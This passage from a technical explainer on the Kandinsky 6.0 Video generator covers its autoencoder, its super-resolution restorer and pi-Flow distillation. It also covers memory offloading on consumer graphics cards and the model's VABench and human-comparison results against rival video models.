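Here MSE is the mean squared error of the pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Higher decibel values are better, and each extra decibel means about 21% less squared error. On a set of 720p videos, the large-cell KVAE reached 35.2 dB, against 34.4 for HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 34.2 for Wan 2.2. But Wan did better on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human perception, with 0.037 against KVAE's 0.058 (lower is better). KVAE also had an advantage because it stores more numbers per cell than HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2, which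 use 32 and 48.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good generation, because an autoencoder can store detail in a form that is hard for a generator to predict. Shutkin and colleagues trained a version with encoder and decoder layers of equal width. It restored videos more accurately than the final design, but a generator trained on its latents produced worse results, so they chose the final design by training generators. In human comparisons of generated images, the large-cell KVAE beat HunyuanVideo 1.5 on every criterion. Against Wan 2.2, it was better at following prompts but worse in visual quality. These tests started from text, so they are only indirect evidence about super-resolution.

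The decoder in the large-cell KVAE has 5.3 times as many parameters as the encoder. Kandinsky Lab lists the whole autoencoder at 2 billion parameters, so the decoder has about 1.7 billion, more than the restorer. The decoder's size helps explain why compiling it (translating it into faster code for the graphics card) roughly halves the time of the super-resolution step.

The family also includes an autoencoder for sound, although Kandinsky 6.0 uses the one from MMAudio. *KVAE-Audio* works directly on 48 kHz waveforms and needs no separate vocoder. Version 3.0 of the family followed in late November 2026, and its audio model supports 48 kHz stereo, according to Sberbank representatives cited by CNews. The new video autoencoder may not work in the Kandinsky 6.0 upscaler, because the latent upscaler and the restorer were trained on the earlier latents. If version 3.0 encodes video differently,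 both would need retraining.

### Learning from damaged footage

A restoration network learns from pairs of clips that show the same thing, one damaged and one clean. No sharp original exists for a clip that Kandinsky generated, so the developers took good footage and damaged it. Of their 150,000 clips, 100,000 came from a 4K collection and about 35,000 from the Kandinsky 5.0 collection. They made the remaining 15,000 by moving a virtual camera across high-resolution photographs. They filtered out footage with compression marks, visible bands in smooth colours or a noise-like ripple, because the network would otherwise learn to reproduce these flaws.

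The developers damaged the clips in two ways. The first imitates ordinary loss of quality, with blur, resizing, noise, and JPEG and video compression, followed by a second round with weaker blur and noise. The second imitates the faults of generated video, such as a hammer handle that bends slightly during the swing. It warps the frames along a grid that changes over time, then adds three or four other kinds of damage, such as motion blur, blending of neighbouring frames, or dropped frames replaced by interpolation.

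The restorer learns by flow matching, like the base model, but generation doesn't start from pure noise. It starts from the damaged latent $z_{LQ}$ with some noise $\varepsilon$ mixed in:

$$\tilde z_{LQ}=\sqrt{1-s^2}\;z_{LQ}+s\,\varepsilon,\qquad s=0.7$$

With $s=0.7$, the damaged latent is multiplied by about 0.71 and the noise by 0.7. The squares of these factors are 0.51 and 0.49, so the mixture is roughly half picture and half noise by power. The large shapes survive, but the noise hides much of the weak detail, including compression marks. The network learns to predict the velocity from the clean latent, at $t=0$, to this noisy one, at $t=1$.

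A larger $s$ would allow more defects to be replaced, but it would also allow the scene to change more. The developers published no comparison of different values.

An error that looks small in the latent can still be obvious on screen. During training, the developers therefore also decoded small parts of the result and compared the pixels with the clean clip in four ways. They measured:

- the plain difference in pixel values;
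- the perceptual difference, using LPIPS;
- the difference in fine detail, such as edges and texture;
- the strength of patterns that repeat every 16 pixels.

The last measure targets a faint grid that the autoencoder can leave across the picture. Each latent cell decodes to a patch of 16×16 pixels, and the grid appears when neighbouring patches don't quite match. In the first two stages, the developers applied the pixel measures only to less noisy examples, with $t$ below 0.7. Because of how they sampled $t$, this was about a third of all examples.

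During training, the restorer also received a clean version of the first frame as a reference in 85% of the examples in the first two stages and in every example in the third. The current pipeline never supplies this frame, so the restorer works without a reference that it had in most of its training examples. The developers kept this input so that a future version could sharpen the first frame with an image upscaler and use it as a guide.

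### Fewer comparisons and fewer passes

The first stage of training took four and a half days on eight H100s and used ordinary attention, in which each token of a tile can draw on all 47,616. The second stage took three more days and used NABLA (Neighborhood Adaptive Block-Level Attention), a sparse form of attention that skips most comparisons that are likely to matter little. Members of the Kandinsky team had developed NABLA for earlier video models.

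NABLA works with blocks of 8×8 tokens. A landscape tile has 24 blocks in each latent frame and 744 in total. The method averages the queries and keys in each block to estimate the attention weights between blocks. For each block, it then keeps the blocks with the largest weights until they add up to at least 80%. If the weights for one block were 0.5, 0.2, 0.12, 0.08 and several smaller ones, NABLA would keep the first three, which add up to 0.82. It then calculates exact attention only for tokens in the selected blocks.

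This selection could miss a nearby block whose importance is lost in the average, so the developers always include a neighbourhood of up to 11 blocks in time, 7 across the picture and 7 down. A landscape tile is six blocks wide and four high, so the neighbourhood covers most or all of its area. It covers at most about a third of the clip's duration, so NABLA saves work mainly by skipping blocks from distant moments. When restoring the nail, the network can still use a sharper view of it from two seconds earlier if the estimate gives that block enough weight.

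The third stage used distillation to reduce the number of network evaluations. The model from the second stage typically needs four to eight evaluations per tile, and the final model needs two. Each evaluation produces ten predictions, and the program interpolates between them to take many small steps without running the network again. A Full HD clip of nine tiles therefore takes 18 evaluations instead of 36 to 72.

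### What the tests measured

The developers tested the latent upscaler on 94 clips that they had kept out of training. They compared it with plain enlargement, in which KVAE decodes the small latent and bilinear interpolation enlarges the pixels. The table shows the latent upscaler's advantage in decibels of PSNR:

| Test footage | At ×2 | At ×4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 5.0 collection, weak damage | −1.37 | +0.03 |
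| 4K collection, weak damage | −0.95 | +0.78 |
| Camera movements over photographs | +0.36 | +1.02 |
| 4K collection, damage over time | +2.16 | +3.26 |
| All clips | +0.11 | +1.30 |

The 1.30 dB gain at ×4 reduces squared error by about 26%. But Full HD uses the ×2 route, where the 0.11 dB gain reduces it by less than 3%, and plain enlargement did better in two of the four groups.

The developers trained the upscaler to turn a small damaged latent into a large latent with the same damage, which the next network then restores. PSNR here measures how closely the upscaler's output matches that damaged target, not how sharp the picture is, so an upscaler that removed the blur would score worse.

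The latent upscaler is useful mainly because it avoids extra encoding. Plain enlargement happens in pixels, so KVAE would have to encode every enlarged tile again before restoration. The developers say skipping this step saves time, but they don't report how long the process takes without the latent upscaler. Stretching the latent as if it were a picture gave only 21.4 dB at ×2, a typical error of about 22 brightness levels, compared with 2 for the latent upscaler.

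For the restorer, the developers used 912 cropped clips per scale from Kandinsky 5.0 Video Lite. These are the results at ×2:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | NABLA | NABLA, two evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality, MUSIQ (higher is better) | 66.05 | 65.29 | 65.81 |
| Video quality, DOVER (higher is better) | 0.733 | 0.728 | 0.735 |
| Excess fine detail in smooth areas (lower is better) | 0.606 | 0.607 | 0.571 |
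| Warp error (lower is better) | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.683 |

The faster versions kept nearly the same quality scores, but the table has no column for plain enlargement, so it doesn't show how much the restorer improves a clip. The crops also came from the previous generation of Kandinsky and did not go through tiling and blending, so the scores don't measure seams.

Automatic scores are a weak basis for choosing an upscaler. Warp error estimates the motion between two neighbouring frames, shifts one frame to match the other, and measures the remaining difference. It can reveal flicker, but a blurred video scores well because it has little detail that could differ. The score for excess detail can penalize real texture along with grid patterns. MUSIQ is designed for ordinary photographs and rates each frame separately.

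The developers therefore based their final choices on people's side-by-side comparisons of the output, both as single tiles and as full frames. They published no results from these comparisons, only three sample scenes that they selected. In a tennis scene, the racket strings become distinct, and in an interview, the glasses and jacket fabric become sharper. The output of the latent upscaler alone looks much like the enlarged input, as intended.

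### How to recognize failures

The simplest way to find the source of a flaw is to compare the Full HD clip with its SD original. If a hand has six fingers in SD, the error came from the base model, and the user needs to generate a new clip. If a flaw appears only in Full HD, running the upscaler again with different noise may fix it.

Seams appear as straight lines or bands where the texture or brightness changes. The restorer processes each tile separately, so it can give the same plank a slightly different grain in neighbouring tiles, and blending mixes the two into a soft strip where the tiles overlap. If the tiles are evenly spaced, vertical seams should lie about 580 to 755 pixels from the left or right edge, and horizontal ones about 290 to 510 pixels from the top or bottom. Seams are easiest to see on plain walls and clear skies. The settings that save memory by decoding a tile in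 shorter segments or strips don't seem to add seams. The developers found that these settings changed about 12% of pixels by one brightness level and created no visible boundaries.

A grid or checkerboard pattern with a spacing of about 16 pixels probably comes from the autoencoder's cells. It is easiest to see in smooth areas such as skin, fog or an out-of-focus background.

Invented texture is harder to recognize because it can look convincing. A distant face or a shop sign may cover only a few pixels in SD, and the restorer has to fill in the missing detail without information from the prompt about who the person is or what the sign should say. The result can be a sharp face that no longer resembles the original, or crisp shapes that aren't letters. When likeness or wording matters, it is safer to have the face or sign fill more of the frame in the SD clip.

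Flicker shows as detail that shimmers or crawls while the object stays still. Each tile covers the whole clip, which should help keep its texture steady, but flicker can still occur. On 24 real clips without added damage, the latent upscaler raised the average warp error by 4.4% at ×2, compared with encoding and decoding the clip and then enlarging it plainly. Among foliage, fur, built structures and textiles, the error was highest for textiles, so clothing and curtains are good places to check for flicker. The cuts between joined clips are also worth checking, because the upscaler processes each clip separately and may give the same jacket a different weave in the next one.

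## Generating faster and on smaller graphics cards

The full Pro model makes 100 passes through its network to generate one clip and uses up to 72.8 GiB of graphics card memory. No consumer card has that much, and even a data-centre H100 takes almost six minutes to generate five seconds of SD video. The developers reduced the number of passes through distillation and the memory use by keeping most of the network off the card. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* describes both methods and gives generation times for seven graphics cards.

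### Ten evaluations in place of a hundred

In distillation, a copy of the finished model (the student) learns to reach the same result as the original (the teacher) in fewer evaluations. The teacher's 100 evaluations are probably 50 steps with two predictions each, one with the prompt and one without, which are combined to strengthen the prompt's effect. ComfyUI's *kandinsky 5*, a documentation page for the previous generation, lists 100 evaluations for the full model and 50 for a variant that no longer needs the second prediction. Kandinsky 6.0's student learns the combined result directly, which halves the number of evaluations. The rest of the saving must come from taking fewer, longer steps.

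A long step, however, keeps following the early, blurred average of many possible clips. The developers solved this with π-Flow, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced for image generators in *pi-Flow* (2025). Each time the student network runs, it produces a small formula, called a policy, that gives the velocity for a whole stretch of the path. The program can then take many short steps along that stretch without running the network again. This is possible because the starting noise fully determines the path, so the policy has to describe only that one path.

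In the simplest version, the DX policy, the student outputs its estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean latent at several moments of the stretch, and the program interpolates between them, as in the upscaler. The velocity at any point is

$$\pi(x_t,t)=\frac{x_t-\hat x_0(t)}{t}$$

Take again a latent that is a single number, with a real value of 2 and noise of −1. Suppose the estimate is 0 at $t=1$ and 1.5 at $t=0.75$. An ordinary model that goes from $t=1$ to $t=0.5$ in one step has only the first estimate. Its velocity is −1, and it ends at −0.5. With the policy, the program takes two short steps:

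$$-1-0.25\times\frac{-1-0}{1}=-0.75,\qquad -0.75-0.25\times\frac{-0.75-1.5}{0.75}=0$$

The result is 0, which is closer to the correct halfway point of 0.5, and the network has still run only once. Kandinsky's student divides the full path into ten stretches and takes 128 short steps in total, about 13 per network evaluation.

The developers don't state which policy the base model uses. Its settings include a grid of ten points, which suggests DX, the policy they name for the upscaler. Chen and colleagues also tested a more elaborate policy that adapts when the latent drifts off the predicted path. With one evaluation per image, it reached an FID of 3.07, against 4.44 for the best DX policy. FID measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. With ten evaluations, the stretches are much shorter, and the choice of policy probably matters less.

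### Training on the student's own path

A student trained on recordings of the teacher's path would learn only from latents that the teacher produced. In real use, a small mistake would lead it to a latent unlike those in its training, where it would make a larger mistake. π-Flow therefore trains the student on the latents that it reaches itself.

For each training example, the program picks one of the ten stretches and runs the student once at its beginning. It follows the resulting policy to a random moment $t$ within the stretch. Then it runs the teacher on the latent it has reached there and compares the two velocities:

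$$L=\tfrac12\,\lVert v_{\text{teacher}}(x_t,t,c)-\pi(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

If the student has drifted, the teacher's velocity points back towards a plausible clip, and the student learns this correction. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that bounds the total error after such training. With $n$ short steps and an average error of $\varepsilon$ per step, the bound grows in proportion to $n\varepsilon$, compared with $n^2\varepsilon$ for training on the teacher's path. For 128 steps, $n^2\varepsilon$ is 128 times as large as $n\varepsilon$. These are worst-case bounds and don't predict actual quality.

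The method only works if the teacher can handle unfamiliar latents. Chen and colleagues found this harder with FLUX.1 dev, an image model that had already been distilled to work without the second prediction, so they introduced the student's path gradually by mixing it with the teacher's. Kandinsky's teacher still makes both predictions, which should make it more robust, but its developers also introduced the student's path gradually. Of 4,000 training steps, a quarter used the teacher's path, a quarter used a mixture, and half used the student's own path.

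### Why the developers rejected other methods

Before choosing π-Flow, the developers tried three distribution-matching methods, DMD, DMD2 and SID, which compare the overall range of the student's clips with the teacher's instead of following a particular path. These methods strongly penalize the student for making a clip the teacher would not have made, but only weakly penalize it for leaving out kinds of clips the teacher makes. The student can therefore do well in training by repeating a few safe results, such as a hammer that always falls at the same moment, and the developers saw this happen. The methods also needed many more graphics cards, because they train additional networks and run the teacher often.

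They also tried consistency methods, which train the student to jump to the same end point from anywhere on a path, but these changed how things moved in the clips. Distillation that removes only the second prediction had the same problem. Parallel Decoding Distillation, a recent method that also follows the teacher's path, converged less reliably than π-Flow and matched the teacher less closely.

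The developers published no measurements from these trials, so other teams can't tell how large the differences were or how much effort went into tuning each method. Outside research supports the point about variety. In tests on two large image models with four evaluations per image, Chen and colleagues found that π-Flow produced clearly more varied pictures than DMD-type distribution-matching methods.

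### Restoring sharpness with a discriminator

After π-Flow training, the student kept the teacher's scenes and movements but lost fine texture. Wood grain became smooth and contrast weaker, and more π-Flow training didn't reliably help. The developers therefore added a short stage of adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real clips from generated ones while the student learns to make clips that the discriminator classifies as real.

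They started from LADD, which *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) presents as a successor to ADD. The discriminator in ADD works on pixels, so every generated latent has to go through the decoder during training, which takes a lot of compute above 512×512 pixels. LADD builds the discriminator from a pretrained diffusion model and works on latents directly. Skipping the decoder is even more useful for video, where it would have to restore 121 frames per clip.

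In Kandinsky, the discriminator consists of the teacher's network with new transformer blocks attached at several depths. Each of these blocks gives one score for the picture and another for the sound. The developers used a hinge loss, which usually has this form:

$$L_D=\max(0,\,1-D(x_{\text{real}}))+\max(0,\,1+D(x_{\text{gen}}))$$

The discriminator $D$ minimizes its loss by scoring real clips above 1 and generated ones below −1. Clips already past those limits add nothing to the loss, so they stop influencing the discriminator. The student trains to raise the scores of its own clips.

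Ordinary LADD prepares the student's input by adding noise to a clean latent, and the student removes the noise in one step. But during generation, a half-finished latent also contains the student's earlier mistakes, such as a plank that is already too smooth. The developers' variant, Sim-LADD, has the student generate the clip from pure noise through all its steps, so the discriminator judges what the student will produce in real use. Training propagates corrections back through the last five of the ten evaluations. Propagating them through all ten needed much more memory and gave comparable quality.

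Both real and generated latents receive some fresh noise before the discriminator sees them, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorize its examples. The noise level comes from a distribution whose median is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3.5}}\approx 0.03$$

At this level, a latent is about 97% clip and 3% noise, so most of its fine texture is still visible. This suits the stage, which is meant to repair texture rather than rearrange the scene. The stage runs for only 300 steps with eight clips each, or 2,400 clips in total, compared with 256,000 examples in the π-Flow stage.

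### How the distilled model compares with the full one

People compared clips from the distilled and full versions of Pro side by side. For clips made from text alone, they preferred the full model by 51% to 49% on average, with no statistically significant difference on any criterion. With a starting image, they preferred the distilled model by 51% to 49% on average. Its lead was statistically significant for fidelity to the starting image and freedom from artifacts, at 57% to 43% on each.

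These percentages give each model half of the ties, so 57% means that the distilled model won outright 14 percentage points more often than the other model. The developers don't explain the improvement. One possible reason is that the adversarial stage used real clips, which gave the student information that its teacher could not provide.

With a starting image, the full model's largest advantage was in how well the sound followed the prompt. People preferred the full model in 15% of comparisons and the distilled one in 8%, with 77% ties. If there were 200 comparisons, that is 30 against 16, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. With some twenty questions across both modes, one such gap is unsurprising. Still, someone whose clip depends on an unusual sound could try the full model before giving up on the prompt.

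Side-by-side tests don't measure variety. Raters compare one clip from each model, so a student model that always produced the same good clip for a given prompt could still do well. The developers say that π-Flow preserved the teacher's variety, but they published no measurement of it. They also ran these tests only on Pro, and reported no word error rate for either distilled model.

### Why the RTX 4090 gains a factor of four

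On an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, the full Pro model takes 955.4 seconds to generate an SD clip and the distilled one takes 235.0. The distilled model is 4.1 times faster, although it uses 10 evaluations instead of 100.

Most of the gap comes from MagCache, which lets the full model skip evaluations predicted to change the latent little. With MagCache, the full Pro model runs only 49 of its 100 evaluations at SD. The distilled model doesn't use MagCache, so the comparison is between 49 evaluations and 10, a factor of 4.9 at most.

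Some of the work also stays the same in both versions, such as encoding the prompt and decoding the result. If every evaluation takes $e$ seconds and this fixed part takes $F$, the two measured times give

$$F+49e=955.4,\qquad F+10e=235.0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $39e=720.4$, so each evaluation takes about 18.5 seconds and the fixed part takes about 50 seconds. Without MagCache, the full model would need about 1,900 seconds, eight times as long as the distilled one. This calculation assumes that all evaluations take equally long, which is only roughly true.

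The same reasoning fits the previous generation well. For a five-second clip from Kandinsky 5.0 Lite on an H100, ComfyUI lists 139 seconds with 100 evaluations and 77 seconds with 50. That implies 1.24 seconds per evaluation and 15 seconds of fixed work, which predicts the 35 seconds listed for the distilled version with 16 evaluations. The page calls the distilled version six times faster. It uses about a sixth as many evaluations as the 100-evaluation version, but generates a clip only about four times faster.

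At Full HD, the upscaler adds about 140 seconds on the RTX 4090, whichever model made the clip. Including this step, distillation shortens the total time from 1,096.7 to 381.0 seconds, a factor of 2.9.

### Keeping two blocks on the card

Distillation saves time but hardly any memory, because the student is as large as its teacher. Each of Pro's 29 billion parameters takes two bytes:

$$29\times10^9\times 2\ \text{bytes}=58\times10^9\ \text{bytes}\approx 54\ \text{GiB}$$

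The text encoder has 7 billion parameters and adds about 13 GiB at the same precision. The rest of the 72.8 GiB holds the latents, the intermediate results and the smaller networks.

The network runs its 60 blocks one after another. With block offloading, only two of them are on the graphics card at any moment, and the others wait in the computer's main memory. While the card computes one block, the next one is copied over. Each block takes about 0.9 GiB, so the two need less than 2 GiB, instead of 54 GiB for all 60.

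Block offloading is fast enough because computing a block takes much longer than loading the next one. At 18.5 seconds per evaluation, the RTX 4090 spends about 0.3 seconds on each block. Its connection to main memory can theoretically carry about 32 GB a second, which would load the next block in about 0.03 seconds. On an H100, the developers found that offloading changed the total time by only a few percent. The clip stays the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

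The developers provide ready-made settings, called presets, for cards with 32, 24 and 16 GB. These are the peaks of memory use in GiB:

| | No offloading | Offloading only | 32 and 24 GB presets | 16 GB preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, SD | 72.8 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Pro, Full HD | 72.8 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Lite, SD | 43.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Lite, Full HD | 44.8 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 |

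With offloading, Lite needs as much memory on the card as Pro, so a small card is no reason to choose Lite. At Full HD, memory use peaks at 39.8 GiB because of the upscaler's decoder. All presets avoid this peak by decoding four frames at a time, and the 16 GB preset also cuts the picture into two strips.

The 16 GB preset saves memory mostly by shrinking and unloading the text encoder. It stores the encoder's parameters in NF4, a format with four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, and removes the encoder from the card after the prompt has been processed. Peak memory use at SD resolution falls by 13.8 GiB, close to the full encoder's size.

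These figures count only the memory that PyTorch, the software library the model runs on, assigns to data, and the running program needs more. On a real 16 GB card, the program occupied 15.1 of the 15.6 GiB available, so running a game or a second AI program on the same card could make generation fail.

The developers offer no preset for 12 GB cards. The peak memory use of 7.9 GiB suggests that SD might fit, but they don't report testing it. The general approach has worked on such a card with another model. *12GB GPU에서 Cosmos 3 Nano 실행* (2026), a Korean summary of a technical post by NVIDIA (2026), describes running a 16-billion-parameter video model on a 12 GB RTX 5070 by sending its blocks to the card one at a time. A clip of about eight seconds took 44 minutes at 720p and 14 minutes at 480p.

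### Which card for which job

The table gives times in seconds for a five-second clip with the distilled models. The last column is a suggestion based on them.

| Card | Lite, SD | Lite, Full HD | Pro, SD | Pro, Full HD | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 174 | 608 | 718 | 1,153 | Drafts with Lite in SD, Pro for chosen scenes |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 68 | 209 | 235 | 381 | Pro in SD, upscaling only the best clips |
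| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 44 | 140 | 175 | 270 | Pro in SD or Full HD |
| H100, 80 GB | 31 | 78 | 88 | 133 | Pro in Full HD |

Upscaling is particularly slow on the RTX 5060 Ti, where it takes more than seven minutes. Making ten drafts with Lite in Full HD would take about 101 minutes, while making them in SD and upscaling only the best one takes 36 minutes.

More memory doesn't by itself make generation faster. The RTX 5080 also has 16 GB and uses the same preset as the RTX 5060 Ti, but it makes a Pro clip in SD in 320 seconds instead of 718, because it computes faster. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, takes 176 seconds, about the same as the RTX 5090, which has a third of the memory. In Full HD, the RTX PRO 6000 takes 331 seconds and is slower than the RTX 5090.

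The developers measured these times after a warm-up run and did not count loading the model or saving the video file. The first clip of a session takes longer, partly because the software first compiles the network's blocks for the card. Comparisons between the H100 and the consumer cards are rough, because the H100 uses a different program for attention and has enough memory to run without block offloading.

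### What can go wrong

**Too little main memory.** Offloading shifts the memory demand from the card to the computer. With the 16 GB preset, Pro takes up about 58 GiB of main memory, which leaves little for anything else on a computer with 64 GB. The other presets keep the text encoder at full precision, which adds around 10 GiB, so 64 GB may be too little. If memory runs out, the operating system moves some of the weights to disk, which is far slower. Every evaluation uses all 58 GB of weights, which adds up to 580 GB over a whole clip. If generation is many times slower than the times in the table and the disk is constantly active, this is probably the cause. Judging by the size of its weights, Lite should need some 48 GiB less, so it is the better choice for a computer with 32 GB.

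Block offloading requires PyTorch 2.13. With version 2.10, it breaks the compiled network. Checking the PyTorch version is a sensible first step when a fresh installation fails, especially on a computer where another AI program has installed an older one.

The 16 GB preset won't exactly recreate a clip made on a larger card, even from the same prompt and starting noise. NF4 allows each parameter of the text encoder only 16 possible values, so the encoded prompt changes slightly, and the change affects every step of generation. The developers don't report whether the clips also get worse. Running the full text encoder on the computer's main processor takes about ten seconds per prompt and reproduces the clip that the 32 GB preset gives.

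Offloading doesn't work with CUDA graphs, whole-model compilation, or Magi, the compiler used for the H100 upscaling times in the previous section. It also works only for generation, so you can't use it to fine-tune Pro on a small card.

ComfyUI's documentation for Kandinsky 5.0 covers models that make silent video, and its files and settings don't apply to version 6.0. Readers can check that a guide names Kandinsky 6.0 and loads an audio autoencoder. The GitHub repository is the best place to look for fixes, since the developers wrote their list of requirements for the release in October.

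## Judging the quality: benchmark scores and human comparisons

Kandinsky's developers ran an automatic benchmark, VABench, on Lite, Pro and LTX 2.5, the successor to Lightricks' LTX-2. They also asked people to compare Pro's clips with those of six other models. Pro beat LTX 2.5 on most of the VABench scores. People found Pro clearly better than the previous Kandinsky but weaker than some commercial models, and their ratings of synchronization contradict the benchmark.

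### What VABench measures

Hua and colleagues built VABench around 778 text prompts in seven categories, including animals, music, human sounds and scenes that break the laws of physics. Another 521 samples test generation from a starting image. Kandinsky's developers published scores for 13 of the benchmark's 15 measures, leaving out speech clarity and artistry, which Hua and colleagues moved to their supplement.

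Some of the measures come from networks trained for a narrow task. NISQA predicts how listeners would rate a voice, and Audiobox rates the appeal and technical quality of the sound. Three other networks measure how well the text matches the picture, the text matches the sound, and the picture matches the sound. Each converts its two inputs into rows of numbers and calculates how similar the rows are. The developers had already used the lip-sync and desync measures to select training clips.

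The remaining scores come from a general model that processes language, video and sound. It gives marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as realism and expressiveness. Its mark for "alignment" covers both the timing of sound and picture and whether they make sense together. The model also checks three to seven details of each clip's picture, and as many of its sound. For the hammer scene, one question might be whether a metallic clink accompanies each strike. If clip $i$ meets $C_i$ of its $K_i$ requirements, the score for $N$ clips is

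$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{K_i}$$

For example, two clips that meet 4 of 5 and 3 of 6 requirements score $(0.8+0.5)/2=0.65$.

Only a little evidence suggests that these scores match human judgment. Hua and colleagues had six professional evaluators rate clips from three systems and found a strong correlation with VABench's results. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so even a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of matching the human one.

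Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVBench* that this kind of scoring is flawed because general matching networks overlook small errors as long as the overall themes agree, and general models have not been trained to spot subtle mismatches. If so, a clip with a calm voice where the prompt asked for a frightened one could still get a good text-to-sound score. Yang and colleagues are promoting a rival benchmark with specially trained evaluators, but the weakness they describe is plausible.

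### Kandinsky's scores against LTX 2.5

These are the results from *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, with the best score in each row in bold. Higher is better except for desync and word error rate.

| Measure | LTX 2.5 | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality and naturalness | 1.427 | 1.477 | **1.496** |
| Audio aesthetics | 3.307 | 3.323 | **3.345** |
| Match of text and picture | 0.185 | 0.227 | **0.229** |
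| Match of text and sound | 0.307 | **0.374** | 0.367 |
| Match of picture and sound | 0.258 | 0.245 | **0.268** |
| Lip-sync | 1.567 | 1.761 | **2.072** |
| Desync | 0.521 | 0.474 | **0.396** |
| Alignment | **4.527** | 4.351 | 4.329 |
| Expressiveness | **4.360** | 4.334 | 4.312 |
| Visual realism | 4.366 | 4.459 | **4.485** |
| Audio realism | 3.663 | **3.900** | 3.893 |
| Requested details in the sound | 0.688 | **0.697** | 0.630 |
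| Requested details in the picture | 0.617 | **0.691** | 0.652 |
| Word error rate (not part of VABench) | **0.099** | 0.103 | 0.117 |

Pro and Lite each beat LTX 2.5 on 10 of the 13 VABench measures. Pro's clearest advantages are in lip-sync, desync and the match between text and picture. Pro comes last of the three models on alignment, expressiveness, requested sound details and word error rate.

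Pro makes about 117 word errors per thousand requested words, and LTX 2.5 makes about 99. Either model makes roughly one error in a ten-word line, so few users would notice the difference in a single clip. The difference matters more to someone producing hundreds of spoken clips, who would have to discard more of Pro's.

Lite has only about a tenth of Pro's parameters but beats it on seven of the fourteen rows, including both scores for requested details. Pro is better at matching lips and sounds to the picture. The developers used only Pro in their human comparisons with other models, so there is no evidence on how much better people would find Pro than Lite.

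The developers tested Lite and Pro at 768×512 pixels but LTX 2.5 in a two-stage Full HD setting, which has 5.3 times as many pixels. It's hard to say which side this favours, because extra detail could make LTX 2.5's clips look more realistic, but enlarging them can add flaws. Resolution should matter less for measures that shrink the frames before scoring them. The Kandinsky test clips also differed slightly in size and shape from the SD clips that users get.

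The developers published no margins of error for these scores. Lite's 0.007 lead over Pro in matching sound to text, for example, is too small to establish that it is better at this.

Pro's scores can't be reliably compared with those of the commercial models that Hua and colleagues tested, because they come from different test runs. All three models in the table above score below 1.5 for speech quality, while the nine systems in the original VABench test range from 2.1 to 3.1. The three models also score lower for audio realism, at 3.7 to 3.9 compared with at least 4.1 in the original test. The original nine include weak combinations of a silent video model and a separate sound model, so LTX 2.5 and Kandinsky are unlikely to be worse than all of them. The two teams probably ran the test differently. Pro's desync of 0.396 therefore doesn't establish that it is better synchronized than Wan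 2.5, which scored 0.462 in the original test.

### How people compared the clips

In the human tests, an annotator saw two clips made from the same prompt by different models and could replay, pause and zoom into either. The developers hid the models' names, randomly chose which clip appeared on the left, and shuffled the tasks.

With the sound off, the annotator first judged overall visual quality, artifacts (such as extra fingers or objects that suddenly vanish), the realism of movement, how well the picture followed the prompt, and camera motion. With the sound on, the annotator then judged speech, synchronization, overall audio quality, how well the sound followed the prompt, and which clip better solved the user's task as a whole. For clips made from a starting image, the annotator also judged how faithfully the clip preserved that image. Asking about the picture first is sensible,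 because a convincing voice might otherwise make the picture seem better.

Annotators could answer any question with a tie or mark it as not applicable, for example if neither clip contained speech. The developers decided each comparison by majority vote and collected at least about 200 comparisons per criterion. They don't state how many people voted on each pair, who they were, or how the developers chose the prompts. Prompts similar to the training captions would favour Kandinsky, even if the comparisons were perfectly blind.

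### The previous Kandinsky

In the clearest result, annotators preferred Kandinsky 6.0 Video to Kandinsky 5.0 Video Pro on every visual criterion, both for clips made from text and for clips made from a starting image. The advantage was large for visual quality and following the prompt, moderate for the realism of movement, and smaller for camera motion in clips made from text. The annotators ignored the sound, so the added sound doesn't explain their preference.

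Sber gives a single figure of 71% preference over the previous version. This fits the direction of the developers' detailed results, but one percentage can't show how the advantage varied between criteria. Its meaning also depends on how Sber counted ties. A share of 71% could mean 71 wins and 29 losses in 100 comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, it could also mean 55 wins, 32 ties and 13 losses:

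$$55+\frac{32}{2}=71$$

With 200 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain a 71% preference. But both models are Sber's, so the result doesn't show how Kandinsky ranks against other companies' models.

### Five rivals

The table shows which model people preferred for clips made from text alone. Bold marks the differences the developers describe as statistically significant. A dash means they state no verdict in their text.

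| Criterion | Kling 2.6 | LTX 2.5 | Veo 3.1 Fast | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Kling | **Pro** | Nearly even | **H3** | **Seedance** |
| Fewer artifacts | Kling | Pro | **Pro** | **H3** | **Seedance** |
| Realistic movement | Nearly even | Pro | Pro, slightly | **H3** | **Seedance** |
| Picture follows prompt | Pro, slightly | Pro | **Veo** | **H3** | **Seedance** |
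| Camera motion | – | Nearly even | **Pro** | Nearly even | – |
| Speech | Mostly ties | **Pro** | Veo | Mostly ties | Pro |
| Synchronization | Mostly ties | LTX | **Veo** | Mostly ties | Mostly ties |
| Audio quality | Mostly ties | LTX | **Veo** | **H3** | – |
| Sound follows prompt | Pro | LTX | **Veo** | **H3** | – |
| Whole task | Nearly even | **Pro** | **Veo** | **H3** | – |

Kling 2.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes a more attractive picture than Pro, with fewer artifacts. Pro is better at producing the requested sounds, especially with a starting image, though in that mode Kling follows the visual part of the prompt better. Most comparisons of speech, synchronization and audio quality were ties, and the rest tended to favour Kling. The two are close on the task as a whole, so a user could reasonably choose Pro for a specific set of sounds or Kling for the picture.

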